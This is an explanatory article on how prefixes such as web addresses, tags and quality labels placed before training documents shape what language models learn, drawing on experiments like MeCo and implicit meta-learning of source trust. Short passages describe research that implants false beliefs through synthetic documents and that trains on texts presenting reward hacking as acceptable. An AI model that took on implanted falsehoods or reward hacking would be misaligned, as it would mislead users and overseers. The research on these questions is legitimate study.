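# How text placed before a passage changes what a language model learns from it

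## How a language model learns from a passage, and where a prefix enters

A language model is a neural network that assigns probabilities to text. Developers train it on an enormous collection of documents, adjusting its weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, until it predicts those documents well. Chat assistants are language models with further training. The facts a model can recall about Warsaw or chess come, directly or indirectly, from passages in its training data.

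A prefix is any text or symbol that developers place before a training passage, such as the web address it came from, a score for its quality, a random string, an instruction, or a sentence about what follows. A tag is a prefix that is a fixed string with little ordinary meaning. Metadata conditioning is training on documents preceded by facts about them, such as source or topic. Some researchers add prefixes so that the model learns more from each document, while others add them so that it picks up less of some unwanted trait. People often call adding a prefix "framing" the passage. Framing can also mean the choice of words inside a text ("tax relief" against "tax cut"), but here it means only placing text before a passage whose own words stay the same.

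### Predicting the next token

Models handle text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, the model puts out a probability for every token that could come next. Multiplying together the probabilities of the tokens that do come next gives the probability of the whole passage. Keskar, McCann and colleagues (2019), in *CTRL*, state this as the standard starting point:

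p(passage) = p(token 1) × p(token 2 | token 1) × p(token 3 | tokens 1 and 2) × …

Training lowers the loss, which is the sum of −log p(token | earlier tokens) over all tokens. The upright bar means "given". With base-2 logarithms, the loss is measured in bits. A token adds 1 bit to the loss if the model gave it a probability of 1/2, 2 bits if the probability was 1/4, and nothing if it was 1.

Suppose a passage reads "Marie Curie was born in Warsaw", and the model gives "Warsaw" a probability of 20% based on the words before it. The loss on that word is about 2.3 bits. At this level, learning from the passage just means that the training procedure works out how the loss would change with each weight and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers it. The next time the passage appears in training, the model might give "Warsaw" a probability of 25%, which lowers the loss to 2 bits.

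Training pushes up the correct token's score in proportion to one minus the probability the model gave it, so a word that the model already expected at 99% changes the weights very little. Anything that makes a word easier to predict, including a prefix, therefore reduces how much that word changes the weights. The loss falls when the model predicts a document's text better, whether or not the text is true. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (Gao, Wettig and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of Apple's Tim Cook, who is the subject of both serious biographies and the meme "Tim doesn't cook anymore" on the web. Ordinary training treats the two as equivalent samples.

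### Conditioning on a prefix

Keskar and colleagues changed the target from p(passage) to p(passage | prefix):

p(passage | prefix) = p(token 1 | prefix) × p(token 2 | prefix, token 1) × …

Adding a prefix doesn't require changing the network, since a prefix is just more earlier text. CTRL, a model with 1.63 billion parameters, was trained on 140 gigabytes of text in which every sequence began with a code for its origin, such as Wikipedia, Horror or Reviews. The codes then steered what the model wrote. Given the opening words "A knife", it wrote about a scream and a weeping spider with the Horror code, and about a satisfied customer who gave the knife 4 stars with the Reviews code.

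One choice remains, which is whether the prefix itself counts towards the loss. If it does, the cost of a training example is

−log p(prefix) − log p(passage | prefix)

and the model learns to produce prefixes as well as to use them. Loss masking drops the first term. The model still reads the prefix, but training never scores its prediction of it. Masking is the usual practice for text that comes first. Gao and colleagues compute the loss over document tokens only, because preliminary trials with the other tokens included gave slightly worse results. Fan, Hashemi and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond URLs*, likewise mask metadata placed before a document. When they move the same metadata to the end they leave the loss on, so that the model has to work out, say, the quality score from the document it has just read.

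A model can learn from a masked prefix, because its error on the passage depends on how it used the prefix, and training adjusts that use. Zhu, Panigrahi and Arora (2025), in *On the Power of Context-Enhanced Learning in LLMs*, compare this to a student solving problems with the textbook open, without trying to memorize it. They set a model an invented translation task with several steps, put phrasebook excerpts before each problem, and computed the loss only on what followed. A model that always has the excerpts can come to depend on them. But when the researchers randomly dropped 20% of the relevant rules during training, the model learned to translate perfectly with no phrasebook. It had stored the rules in its weights, although the loss was never computed on a phrasebook token. The method failed with a model that had not already learned to use a phrasebook in its prompt.

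### In the prompt and in the weights

That experiment involves both in-context and out-of-context learning. In-context learning uses information in the prompt, with no change to the weights. Out-of-context learning uses information that the model saw only in training. *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources* (Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2024) uses the term "out-of-context learning" for cases where a model can work out what an invented alias refers to only from other documents.

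*Taken out of context* (Berglund, Stickland and colleagues, 2023) gives the standard example. If a model is told in its prompt to answer in German and is then asked about the weather, it answers in German using information in its context. Suppose the model is instead finetuned on two statements, that the company Latent AI makes a chatbot called Pangolin and that Pangolin answers in German. It is then asked, in a fresh prompt, how Latent AI's chatbot would reply to "What's the weather like today?" The prompt mentions neither Pangolin nor German, so a German reply has to come from the weights. Models failed this test when each statement appeared in a single wording. With 300 paraphrases of each description, they succeeded when the prompt named the chatbot and partly succeeded when it named only the company.

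Information in a model's weights tends to be harder for the model to use than the same information in the prompt. *Taken out of context* tested models from the GPT-3 period, but *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning* (2025) supports the same conclusion. In its controlled comparisons, models generalized new information better on average from the prompt than from finetuning.

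During training, the model can use a prefix as context for predicting the passage, as it would use any prompt. After training, the prefix is usually gone and only the changes to the weights remain. The hard question is how the prefix's help in predicting the passage affects those changes.

### Stages of training and synthetic documents

A prefix can be added at any stage of training. Pretraining comes first and is by far the largest stage, with trillions of tokens of web text. Midtraining comes next, followed by post-training, which turns the model into an assistant. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) notes that midtraining has no standard definition and uses the term for any intermediate phase, typically one that mixes more specialized material such as code, mathematics and instructions into general text. *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay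 Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) lists extending models to longer inputs as another use. Finetuning is a looser term for any further training of an existing model on a smaller, chosen dataset. Much of post-training consists of finetuning, but researchers also finetune models purely for experiments.

The order of training stages can matter a good deal. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) added a stage between pretraining and alignment finetuning, in which they trained models on documents discussing a Model Spec, a statement of how the model should behave. Two models with identical finetuning could then adopt different values, depending on the spec in those documents.

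Those documents were synthetic, and many of the experiments on prefixes use a related technique, synthetic document finetuning, which is further training on many machine-written documents that all assume some chosen claim is true. *Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025) describes a typical recipe. The researchers begin with a "universe context", several paragraphs about a world in which the claim holds, for instance one where bakers normally bake cakes at 450°F instead of 350°F. A language model proposes types of document (news articles, textbooks, academic papers) and ideas within each type, then writes and revises the documents. The researchers put the same short tag in front of every document, mask it, and mix 40,000 of the documents with 40,000 ordinary web pages. They then finetune an existing assistant model on the mixture, using the plain next-token loss from pretraining.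 Without the tag and the web pages, the model brings up the implanted claim in answer to unrelated questions.

*Shallow Beliefs* (2026) applies the same recipe, including the masked tag, to about 56,000 documents that present reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how a task is scored) as compatible with good behaviour.

A constant tag gives the model no information about the document that follows it. In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) instead used a prefix that stated the false fact each document assumes. They trained one model on documents about up to 10,000 such facts, with the prefix masked, and then put new false facts in the same place in the prefix. On simple questions, the trained model acted on the new fact without citing the prompt as its source 86% of the time, compared with 9% for the original model. Training on p(document | fact)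 over thousands of facts had taught the model to treat whatever fact appears there as known.

### The chemist and the thief

An invented example shows how conditioning changes probabilities. Two sources write equally often about a woman named Ilse Varga. Source A calls her a chemist 90% of the time and a thief 10%. Source B does the reverse. Every passage begins "Ilse Varga is a", and the next word is "chemist" or "thief".

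If a model's training text never includes the source, the two words appear equally often in it. The model's best prediction is then 50/50, and the loss is 1 bit per passage. Further training can't reduce this loss, because the text before the word contains no more information about which word comes next.

Now put the source's name in front. Behind A the best prediction is 90% chemist, behind B it is 90% thief. The expected word costs −log₂ 0.9, about 0.15 bits, and the unexpected one costs −log₂ 0.1, about 3.32 bits. On average:

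0.9 × 0.15 + 0.1 × 3.32 ≈ 0.47 bits

The saving of 0.53 bits is exactly the information that the source's name carries about the claim. The prefix also changes which examples cause large weight updates. In a trained model, "thief" causes a large update after A, where the model gives it a low probability, and a very small one after B, where its probability is high.

Then take the name away and ask who Ilse Varga is. If w is the probability that the missing source is A, the answer has to be

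p(chemist) = w × 0.9 + (1 − w) × 0.1

*When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (Higuchi, Nishikawa and colleagues, 2025) gives the general form. A prediction without the metadata is an average of the predictions for each possible value of the metadata, weighted by the probability of that value given the prompt. In the Varga case the right weight w is one half and the right answer is 50%. If a model has trained only on passages with the source named and masked, its loss never depended on w. Any value from 0 to 1 fits the training data equally well, so the model's answer to the bare question could fall anywhere from 10% to 90% chemist. It could even fall outside that range, since training never included a question without a source. If the model answers as it would for source A, it gives 90% where 50% is correct, and its average loss is 1.74 bits, which is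 higher than that of a model trained without any source names.

Leaving the prefix unmasked adds 1 bit of loss for predicting which source comes up, so the model learns that A and B are equally common. The weights then contain all the information needed for the right answer, but this helps less than one might hope because no training example has required the model to combine that information.

Clues in the prompt can improve the prediction. If A writes formally and B in slang, a formal question moves w towards 1. Higuchi and colleagues found this pattern in text generated from artificial grammars, with metadata that revealed which rules had produced each sentence. Given the first five tokens of a sentence and no metadata, a model trained without metadata completed it grammatically 81% of the time, and a model trained with full metadata never did. Given fifty tokens, enough to identify the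 rules, the two models performed about equally well. Half of the second model's training sentences had no metadata, so including such text in training does not guarantee good predictions when metadata is missing.

Including some passages without a source usually helps, and in the Varga case it should be enough, because even a modest share of them teaches the 50/50 answer directly. Gao and colleagues found that the average score on ten tasks fell from 55.7 to 50.3 when a model trained only with web addresses was tested without them. Their remedy is a cooldown, in which the final 10% of training uses plain documents. *URLs Help, Topics Guide* (2025) instead spreads the plain 10% throughout training, so the model can be used without a prefix at any point in the run.

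### Four views of what a prefix does

The arithmetic determines the best predictions, but not what a real network stores about Ilse Varga, because a real network has limited capacity and many other passages to fit. There are four views on what it stores.

- **Speed:** a prefix that names the source sorts out conflicting material, so the model learns the same things from fewer documents.
- **Trust:** the model learns from each source's record how far to rely on it, and then takes in more from later passages that carry a reliable source's mark.
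- **Confinement:** a prefix that already accounts for some trait in the passage keeps the trait from spreading to prompts without the prefix, which is the idea behind inoculation prompting, where, as Anthropic puts it, developers instruct models to misbehave in training to improve their behaviour in testing.
- **Indifference:** the passage goes into the weights whatever stands before it.

These views differ in what they predict when the prefix is absent. Suppose a model has read only source B's passages, each with B's name in front, and is then asked about Varga with no source given. The indifference view predicts that it will call her a thief about as readily as if B's name had never been there, while the confinement view predicts that it will do so much less. On the trust view, the answer depends on how reliable B has proved in other matters. On the speed view, the model should still use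 what it learned, as long as it has also had some practice on text without a prefix.

The four accounts also disagree about whether the prefix's meaning matters. If B's name were replaced with a random string used just as consistently, the result need not change under the speed account, because the string would still group the same passages together. Under the trust account, the string can build up the same track record as the name. The confinement account seems to require a meaningful prefix, because an instruction has to mean something before it can account for a trait. The indifference account makes the boldest prediction, that the model would still call Varga a thief even if the prefix stated that the next sentence was false.

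## The view that naming the source helps a model learn

In the Varga example, naming the source saved the model about half a bit per passage, but only while the name was there. According to the speed view, the benefit lasts, so it should show even when the model is no longer given the name. The best evidence comes from researchers who trained otherwise identical models with and without web addresses in front of the documents.

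### Control codes and junk biographies

Keskar and colleagues built CTRL, an early model trained with prefixes, so that people could control what it wrote, rather than to help it learn. For one large collection of web pages, they used each page's full address as the prefix, and the model learned enough about how addresses are built to respond to ones that never existed. Given an invented CNN address about a US president meeting the British prime minister, it wrote about Bush and Blair when the address contained the year 2007, Obama and Cameron for 2014, and Trump and May for 2018.

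They also ran the model in reverse, to guess which source a text came from:

p(source | text) ∝ p(text | source) × p(source)

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to". With all sources treated as equally likely beforehand, the best match for "Global warming is a lie." was a Reddit forum for unpopular opinions. Removing the full stop changed the best match to a forum for simple explanations, so the guesses were fragile. Still, a model of this kind does hold information linking text to sources, which it needs in order to fill in a missing source from clues in the prompt.

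Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, tested a separate question, whether a prefix changes how much a model stores. They trained models on biographies of invented people, each giving six attributes, such as birth date and employer. They used a model's accuracy on these attributes to calculate a lower bound on the bits of knowledge in its weights. Models stored about 2 bits per parameter when trained on each fact 1,000 times, and about 1 when trained on each fact 100 times.

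The next experiment added junk data. One eighth of the training tokens described the people the model would be tested on, and the rest described people from a pool of 100 million, so large that each appeared less than once on average. Training was eight times longer so that each useful fact still appeared 100 times, but the model's capacity for useful facts fell by a factor of 20 compared with the run without junk. With 300 exposures to each useful fact, capacity was still lower by a factor of 3, and with 1,000 exposures, by a factor of 1.3.

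Allen-Zhu and Li remedied this by adding a single special token to the start of every useful biography. With the token, capacity at 100 exposures fell only by a factor of 2, and 300 exposures matched the capacity reached with 100 exposures and no junk. They compare the token to putting "wikipedia.org" in front of every Wikipedia paragraph, and conclude that models can learn on their own which domains are rich in knowledge and prioritize them.

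That conclusion needs some care, because the junk biographies were the same kind of text as the useful ones and no less accurate. They differed only in that the useful ones were repeated. When the junk instead repeated the same 1,000 people, it did no harm. So the token indicated which facts would recur, and the model would presumably treat a domain that repeated one falsehood a hundred times the same way as one that repeated a truth. The setting is also much simpler than the web, with two sources instead of millions.

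### The same score with a third less data

Gao and colleagues tested the idea on real web text. Their method, MeCo ("metadata conditioning then cooldown"), puts a masked web domain, such as en.wikipedia.org, before each document for the first 90% of training and ends with a cooldown. The method requires almost no extra work because web crawls already record the address of every page.

The main MeCo experiment used models with 1.6 billion parameters and a filtered web collection called DCLM. After 160 billion tokens, the standard model averaged 55.7 on ten question-answering tests, with five worked examples in each prompt. The MeCo model averaged 56.7 on the same amount of text. A standard model needed 240 billion tokens to reach 56.7, which took 2,304 hours of GPU time instead of 1,536. The researchers also trained a model on 160 billion tokens that a quality classifier had picked from a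 larger pool, and it scored 56.0.

They repeated the comparison with other model sizes and two other web collections:

| Model size | Training text | Standard | With addresses | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | DCLM, 160 billion tokens | 51.5 | 51.7 | 0.2 |
| 1.6 billion | DCLM, 160 billion tokens | 55.7 | 56.7 | 1.0 |
| 3 billion | DCLM, 160 billion tokens | 59.2 | 59.8 | 0.6 |
| 8 billion | DCLM, 80 billion tokens | 57.8 | 58.4 | 0.6 |
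| 1.6 billion | RefinedWeb, 160 billion tokens | 53.2 | 54.0 | 0.8 |
| 1.6 billion | C4, 160 billion tokens | 50.5 | 51.6 | 1.1 |

Models trained with the addresses did better in all six comparisons. If the prefix made no difference and each result were a coin flip, that would happen about once in 64 tries, so the effect is probably real. Its size is much less certain, because pretraining is expensive and each figure comes from a single training run. To estimate the noise, the researchers repeated the last tenth of the standard 1.6-billion run with three different sets of data and got averages of 55.7, 55.5 and 55.6. The small spread is reassuring, but the three runs shared the first nine tenths of their training, so they don't measure how much the score would vary if training were restarted from the beginning.

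The results on individual tests give more reason for caution. More than half of the one-point gain in the main experiment comes from OpenBookQA, a set of elementary science questions, where the standard model scored 46.0 and the MeCo model 51.2. The standard model had scored 50.2 after only 48 billion tokens, so its final score looks like a low point. Over the other nine tests the average gain is about half a point, and the MeCo model did slightly worse than the standard one on three of them.

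"A third less data" also sounds bigger than "one point", although they describe the same result. Scores rise slowly at this stage of training, so a small improvement would otherwise take a lot of extra text.

The perplexity results raise a further problem. Perplexity is the training loss converted into a number of options, so a perplexity of 13 means that the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing between 13 equally likely tokens. On text held back from training, the MeCo model's perplexity was 13.3, against 13.2 for the standard model and 12.9 for the standard model trained on 240 billion tokens. So the extra text made the standard model better at predicting new documents, but adding addresses did not. Gao and colleagues reply, fairly, that perplexity is often a poor guide to performance on tests. Even so, the results narrow the claim. Addresses seem to improve something that these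 tests measure, but they are not a general substitute for more text.

### Steering with real and invented addresses

Addresses can also be used after the cooldown, because putting one in front of a prompt changes the model's answers. Gao and colleagues invented a suitable address for each test, such as factquizmaster.com for OpenBookQA and socialskillsassessment.com for a test about social situations, without trying alternatives. The MeCo model's average score rose from 56.7 to 57.2. The standard model's rose only from 55.7 to 55.8, so most of the effect depends on having trained with addresses.

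The choice of address matters more when the prompt contains no worked examples, because little else then indicates what kind of text should follow. On CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, the MeCo model scored 54.7 without an address, 60.9 when the prompt began with the address of the trivia site factmonster.com, and 53.6 when it began with that of 4chan.org, an anonymous message board known for offensive posts. Most of the 7.3-point gap between the two addresses is therefore the gain from the trivia site's address, and only about a point is the loss from the message board's.

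Starting with a web address can also make a model's output less toxic. The researchers had each model write 4,096 short texts without a prompt, repeated this with the texts starting after en.wikipedia.org, and scored the results with a classifier for toxic comments. The address lowered the average toxicity of both models' texts, with a larger drop for the MeCo model. The texts MeCo wrote after the address were several times less likely to be toxic than those the standard model wrote without a prompt. Some of this difference must come from genre, since encyclopedia articles rarely contain insults.

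### Full addresses and coarse labels

*URLs Help, Topics Guide* is the closest to an independent test of this view, which its results both support and complicate. Researchers at the Swiss university EPFL trained models with 1.5 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of FineWeb-Edu, a set of web pages chosen for their educational value. They compared three kinds of prefix: the full web address, a score from 0 to 5 for educational quality, and a label for topic and format (576 possible combinations).

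Only the addresses sped up learning. With five worked examples in the prompt, the model trained with addresses averaged 47.8 on nine tests, against 46.7 for the standard model, and it needed only 60 billion tokens to match the standard model's results at 100 billion. The model trained with quality scores averaged 46.6, and the one trained with topic labels averaged 46.7. To check whether the extra tokens alone made a difference, the researchers also trained a model with empty prefixes, which scored 46.7.

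Without worked examples, however, the advantage of addresses almost disappeared (46.9 against 46.7). The model that Higuchi and colleagues trained on artificial grammars with metadata also needed long prompts. This pattern is easier to explain if the model's knowledge is organized by source and the prompt has to hint at which source is relevant. If addresses only put more facts into the weights, they should also improve answers to a bare question.

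The EPFL researchers also tried MeCo itself and found no gain, with a score of 46.7, which is a bigger problem for the speed view. They suggest that differences in dataset, model and testing software may explain the result. The amount of detail may also matter, since MeCo shows only the domain, and Fan and colleagues later found that the domain alone helps less than the full address. Combining prefixes didn't help either, as adding quality scores to the addresses lowered the average to 46.1, below the standard model.

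In this experiment, unlike in the MeCo one, addresses lowered perplexity from early in training. But perplexity was measured on the training text, where the model usually had the address in its context. Some of the drop comes from the information the address gives about the document, like the half bit in the Varga example. The drop is therefore weak evidence of how well the model would predict the same text without the address.

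The coarse labels didn't speed up learning, but they were useful for steering the model. Adding a fitting topic label before the test questions raised the average score of the model trained with labels from 46.7 to 47.5. Its CommonsenseQA score rose from 42.6 to 46.0, but the standard model scored 45.1, so much of that gain made up for a drop caused by training with labels.

They also strengthened the effect of a prefix by comparing the model's predictions with and without it. The score for each possible next token is

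p(token | no prefix) × [p(token | prefix) / p(token | no prefix)]^γ

where γ, the Greek letter gamma, sets the strength. At γ = 1 this is ordinary prediction with the prefix, and anything higher exaggerates the difference that the prefix makes. Suppose a model calls Ilse Varga a chemist with a probability of 50% without a source and 90% behind source A. With γ = 1.5, the setting the researchers mostly used, the 90% becomes about 96% once the scores are rescaled to add up to one. The result no longer reflects how confident the model really is, so the method suits writing better than tests that rely on the model's probabilities.

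Labels may sometimes speed up learning. In *KoCo*, Li, Cai and Shen (2026) had a small language model describe each document by its source, type of content and how long its information stays valid. A typical prefix is "Source: Academic; Content: Reference; Stability: Evergreen". Models of 300 and 600 million parameters, trained from scratch on 8 billion tokens, learned about 30% faster with these descriptions.

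The researchers then trained the 1.6-billion-parameter MeCo model on another 8 billion tokens. Its average score on ten tests rose from 52.42 to 53.48 when the documents came with descriptions, and fell to 51.64 when the same documents came without them. About half of the rise again came from a single test, this time of following instructions. Leaving out any one of the description's three parts changed the average by less than 0.2 points, which is too little to tell which part matters.

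Greater detail in the prefixes may explain the difference from the EPFL result. The labelling model was told to include the web domain and describe the field of knowledge, so a KoCo prefix could hold much more information than one of 576 labels. The benefit is unlikely to have come from knowledge passed on by the labelling model, because a much smaller labeller worked about as well.

For news text, *MAPLE* (2026) reports that keeping source information in training gives a "modest but consistent" benefit beyond that of including the same information only in the prompt. The web address probably accounts for most of this benefit, since it often reveals the outlet and the country. This information matters when the right answer to a question depends on where the person asking lives.

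### Use in a large model

These experiments are small by current standards, but at least one developer has used the technique in a large model. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) describes a model by the Chinese company StepFun with 196 billion parameters, of which 11 billion are active for each token. Each training document began with a readable line giving its type (such as code, book or web page), language, domain and source.

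StepFun handled the loss differently from MeCo. For about the first 3.8 trillion tokens, the model had to predict this line as well as the document. After that, the line stayed in place but no longer counted towards the loss. The team reasoned that the model had probably learned to use the line by then, and that training could concentrate on the documents.

StepFun says it added the line because earlier research found gains in efficiency, since knowing what kind of text is coming makes the next token easier to predict. A serious developer thought the method worth using, but this isn't further evidence that it works, because StepFun's description includes no comparison with a model trained without the line. Easier prediction also doesn't by itself mean more learning, since easily guessed tokens change the weights less.

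### Two explanations

Gao and colleagues say they don't know how the prefix helps, but they offer two tentative explanations. One is that the model learns which sources are useful and prioritizes their documents. In effect, it would adjust the mixture of its own training data, as developers already do by hand with good results. The other is that addresses help the model organize what it reads, even if it hasn't learned which sources are better.

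The junk experiment is the best support for the idea of priority, since a token led the model to store more from the text it marked. But "useful" here can only mean useful for predicting text, since the loss measures only that.

Quality scores didn't help at all in the EPFL experiment, which is evidence against this explanation. If the benefit came from knowing which documents are good, a direct quality score should help at least as much as an address. The result isn't decisive, because FineWeb-Edu had already left out most poor pages, so the remaining pages differed less in quality.

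If addresses mainly help a model organize what it learns, that would help explain why detailed addresses work better than coarse labels, and why the EPFL gain depended on having examples in the prompt. It also fits the finding by Gao and colleagues that random strings worked as well as real addresses, although a model could in principle learn to favour a random string too. Li and colleagues found that their KoCo model's activations for 20 lasting facts and 20 passing opinions formed separate clusters, whereas those of a standard model overlapped. This is consistent with better organization, but 40 sentences is a small sample.

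The KoCo model also seems to associate some kinds of source with more accurate answers, and to use that association when the prompt names a source. On TruthfulQA, which tests for common misconceptions, it scored 36.6 without a prefix, 40.4 with a prefix for an official FAQ, and 34.8 with one for a personal opinion on x.com. The model could still have learned equally well from both kinds of page during training.

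## The view that models learn which sources to believe

The KoCo model's answers varied with the kind of source named in the prompt. The trust view instead predicts that, during training, a source's track record affects how much a model learns from that source's later passages, and that the difference remains when the prompt names no source.

Most of the evidence comes from Krasheninnikov and colleagues, who named the effect implicit meta-learning. Meta-learning means learning how to learn. Researchers usually design training to produce it, for example with MAML, an algorithm that searches for starting weights from which further training will generalize well. Here, ordinary next-token training had a similar result without being designed to. Krasheninnikov and colleagues say a model "internalizes" a statement when it treats the statement as true in answering related questions. For example,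 a model that had internalized "The Eiffel Tower is in Rome" would tell someone who wanted to visit the tower to go to Rome.

### Two tags and 4,000 famous people

Real sources such as Wikipedia already have a track record in a model's pretraining data, so the researchers invented two sources that had none, each a tag of six random characters. One, the trusted tag, always came before true definitions, and the other, the untrusted tag, always came before false ones.

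The researchers used Pythia, an open model with 2.8 billion parameters. The definitions concerned 4,000 well-known people from a database, with six questions about each: gender, date of birth, date of death, region, occupation and nationality. The researchers gave the dates only as centuries or decades, because an exact birthday would identify someone almost as well as a name.

They then replaced each person's name with a random alias. A definition is a one-line document containing a tag, an alias and a name, such as "qwerty xyz Cleopatra". The questions and answers are in separate documents that use only the alias, so the model never reads a definition and a question together and has to connect them through its weights. Because the aliases are invented, a definition counts as "true" here if the answers elsewhere in the training data fit the person it names.

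Stage one used 70% of the people. A thousand of them had true definitions preceded by the trusted tag, and another thousand had false definitions preceded by the untrusted tag. The rest had no definitions and served as a comparison. The model trained on five of the six questions about each person, and the researchers kept the sixth for testing.

The model reads "qwerty xyz Cleopatra" in one document, and in others it reads that the alias xyz was a queen. If it connects the two, it can better predict the other answers about xyz, which lowers the training loss. For the alias abc, the text with the untrusted tag links abc to Socrates, but according to the answers, abc lived in the UK. Connecting these documents makes the predictions worse.

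In stage two, the researchers trained the model only on definitions of new aliases for new people. The definition of bgn as Darwin came after the trusted tag, and the definition of qwe as Curie came after the untrusted tag. The researchers then asked all six questions about bgn and qwe, with no tag in the prompt, and marked an answer correct if it was true of Darwin (for bgn) or Curie (for qwe).

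| Alias | Stage | Tag | Name in the definition | Questions in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| xyz | One | Trusted | Cleopatra | Five, with answers that fit Cleopatra |
| abc | One | Untrusted | Socrates | Five, with answers that don't fit Socrates |
| bgn | Two | Trusted | Darwin | None |
| qwe | Two | Untrusted | Curie | None |

Stage two makes this a test of learning. Its training data contains no questions, so the model gains nothing during that stage by treating the two tags differently. The model also learned to predict both kinds of definition almost equally well, as measured by training loss. If stage one had not changed how the model learns, its answers about bgn and qwe should have been equally good.

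### What the model took in

The model answered more questions correctly about people whose definitions had carried the trusted tag. The researchers ran the experiment 20 times, with new aliases, new tags and a new division of the people each time, so the result doesn't depend on a particular alias or tag. They describe the differences as small but significant.

They also asked more directly who an alias was, what it meant, what it stood for and what its name was. Accuracy was lower on the question about the name, but the gap between the tags was wider. This result is more convincing because the training data contained no questions of that kind.

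The effect was just as strong when the researchers mixed the data from both stages into a single round of training. It also appeared with questions about films, books and other creative works, although the gap was smaller on the kinds of question the model had trained on.

The effect doesn't depend on pretraining either. The researchers trained a much smaller model from scratch on aliases for the numbers 0 to 99, with questions about whether an alias's number appeared in a list of eight. The effect was weak but statistically clear over 50 runs. With more than the original 12 training questions per alias, the model's accuracy could reach 99%, and the definitions stopped making a difference. This makes sense, because a definition adds nothing when the model can work out the number from the questions.

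An image-recognition network also showed the effect, with a row of black and white squares as the tag and grids of handwritten digits as the aliases. The gap appeared only when there were at least 50 aliases, and it grew as the researchers added more.

### What makes the effect stronger or weaker

The effect was stronger in larger models. Among the Pythia models, it first became noticeable at 1 billion parameters, and Llama 2, with 7 billion, showed it too. Size may matter partly because larger models have learned more facts. A model can't detect that a definition of Socrates is false, for example, unless it has learned that Socrates didn't live in the UK. T5, which has a different architecture, gave mixed results and showed no sign of the effect in two-stage training on the questions about creative works.

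Smaller batches also strengthened the effect. A batch is the set of examples that training averages over before each update to the weights. With the largest batches, of about 16,000 examples, the effect nearly disappeared. But the model's accuracy on everything else fell too, so it is unclear whether large batches weakened the effect specifically or learning in general.

The effect was clear only when the person's name came last, as in "tag, alias, name" or "alias, tag, name". When the alias came after the name, the model mostly failed to learn the connection. This fits a known weakness of language models called the reversal curse, in which a model trained on "A is B" often fails to learn "B is A". Names appear in every position in ordinary prose, so if the effect occurs in pretraining, it is probably inconsistent.

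In the most informative variation, the researchers changed how well the tags predicted truth by adding exceptions. A fraction α of the trusted tag's definitions were true, and the same fraction of the untrusted tag's were false. At α = 0.5 the tags carried no information, and the model distinguished definitions only by whether they agreed with the questions. The gap between the tags grew as α rose. At α = 0.95, when the researchers asked for an alias's name, the model absorbed false definitions with the trusted tag more than true ones with the untrusted tag. The source's general record outweighed five training questions about that alias. In the Varga example, this would be like a model still calling her a chemist because source A is usually right, although everything else it had read about her pointed to theft.

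### Results that fit less well

After stage one, the model did slightly worse on aliases with false definitions, which carried the untrusted tag, than on aliases with no definition. It had therefore learned some of the falsehoods, even though this could only make the training questions harder. The researchers think it probably did so by simple association, because the alias and the wrong name appeared next to each other.

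In stage two, the researchers also included definitions behind a third tag that the model had never seen. When they asked for an alias's name, the model did better on these than on definitions behind the trusted tag, even though the trusted tag had a perfect record. The model had apparently learned to take in less from the untrusted tag without learning to take in more from the trusted one. When the researchers trained on both stages together, the model did better with the trusted tag than with the new one, and they say they are unsure how to explain the difference. The safest conclusion is that a model learns more from a source with a good record than from one with a worse record. It is still unclear whether a good record helps compared with having no record.

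### TechNews and BusinessNews

Berglund and colleagues tested source reliability in a much larger model, the 175-billion-parameter version of GPT-3, using invented chatbots like the German-speaking Pangolin. Their training data covered 60 chatbots. Two fictitious outlets, TechNews and BusinessNews, described each chatbot differently, and each description followed the outlet's name. For 40 of the chatbots, the data also included descriptions with no outlet named, each matching one of the two outlets' versions. TechNews's reliability was the share of these descriptions that matched its version, and BusinessNews's was the remaining share.

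The researchers then asked the model what the other 20 chatbots did. For each of these, it had read two conflicting descriptions and nothing that confirmed either one. The model gave TechNews's version 98% of the time when TechNews was 100% reliable, 100% of the time at 90% reliability, and 92% of the time at 75%. When both outlets were right half the time, it gave TechNews's version 60% of the time, which is close to an even split given how much the five runs varied.

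These numbers are much more striking than the small gaps in the alias experiment, but they support a weaker conclusion. The data included text without an outlet in front, and that text mostly agreed with TechNews. A model could therefore learn that unlabelled descriptions tend to follow TechNews, which amounts to learning the weight w in the Varga example. It might have stored both outlets' descriptions equally well and given TechNews's when asked, so the experiment doesn't show that it learned less from BusinessNews.

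The test also covered only recall. Early attempts to see whether the model would act as the more reliable outlet described gave inconclusive results.

*Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) offers one explanation for both experiments. Abduction is reasoning from evidence to the hypothesis that best explains it. In this account, the hypothesis is that a source is reliable, and the evidence is that other training documents support what the source says. This describes the pattern well but does not explain how changes to the weights produce it.

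### Gradients that point the same way

Krasheninnikov and colleagues propose two mechanisms, and the first concerns gradients. A passage's gradient lists, for each weight, how the loss would change with that weight, and training moves the weights a small step against it. If that step has size η (the Greek letter eta), then training on a definition changes the loss on a related question by roughly

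change in question loss ≈ −η × (∇definition · ∇question)

where ∇ means "the gradient of" and the dot stands for multiplying the two lists item by item and adding up the results. If the gradients point in similar directions, learning that bgn is Darwin also lowers the loss on "What did bgn do?" If they are unrelated, the definition goes into the weights without helping with the question.

The hypothesis is that stage one brings the model to a point where the trusted tag makes these gradients line up better than the untrusted tag does. To test it, the researchers measured the average alignment:

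alignment = (1/n) Σᵢ (1/k) Σⱼ ρ(∇definitionᵢ, ∇questionᵢⱼ)

Here n is the number of definitions, k is the number of questions about each, and ρ is the similarity between two gradients. Their main measure of similarity was cosine similarity, which is 1 for gradients in the same direction and 0 for unrelated ones. They measured it for the stage-two aliases before the model had trained on any of them. The gradients were indeed more aligned for definitions marked with the trusted tag.

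Another measure, the squared distance between the gradients, showed no difference or even a difference in the opposite direction. The researchers attribute this to the trusted tag's larger gradients, which are further apart even when their directions agree. This isn't a serious problem for the hypothesis, because the formula for the change in loss uses the product of the gradients, not the distance between them.

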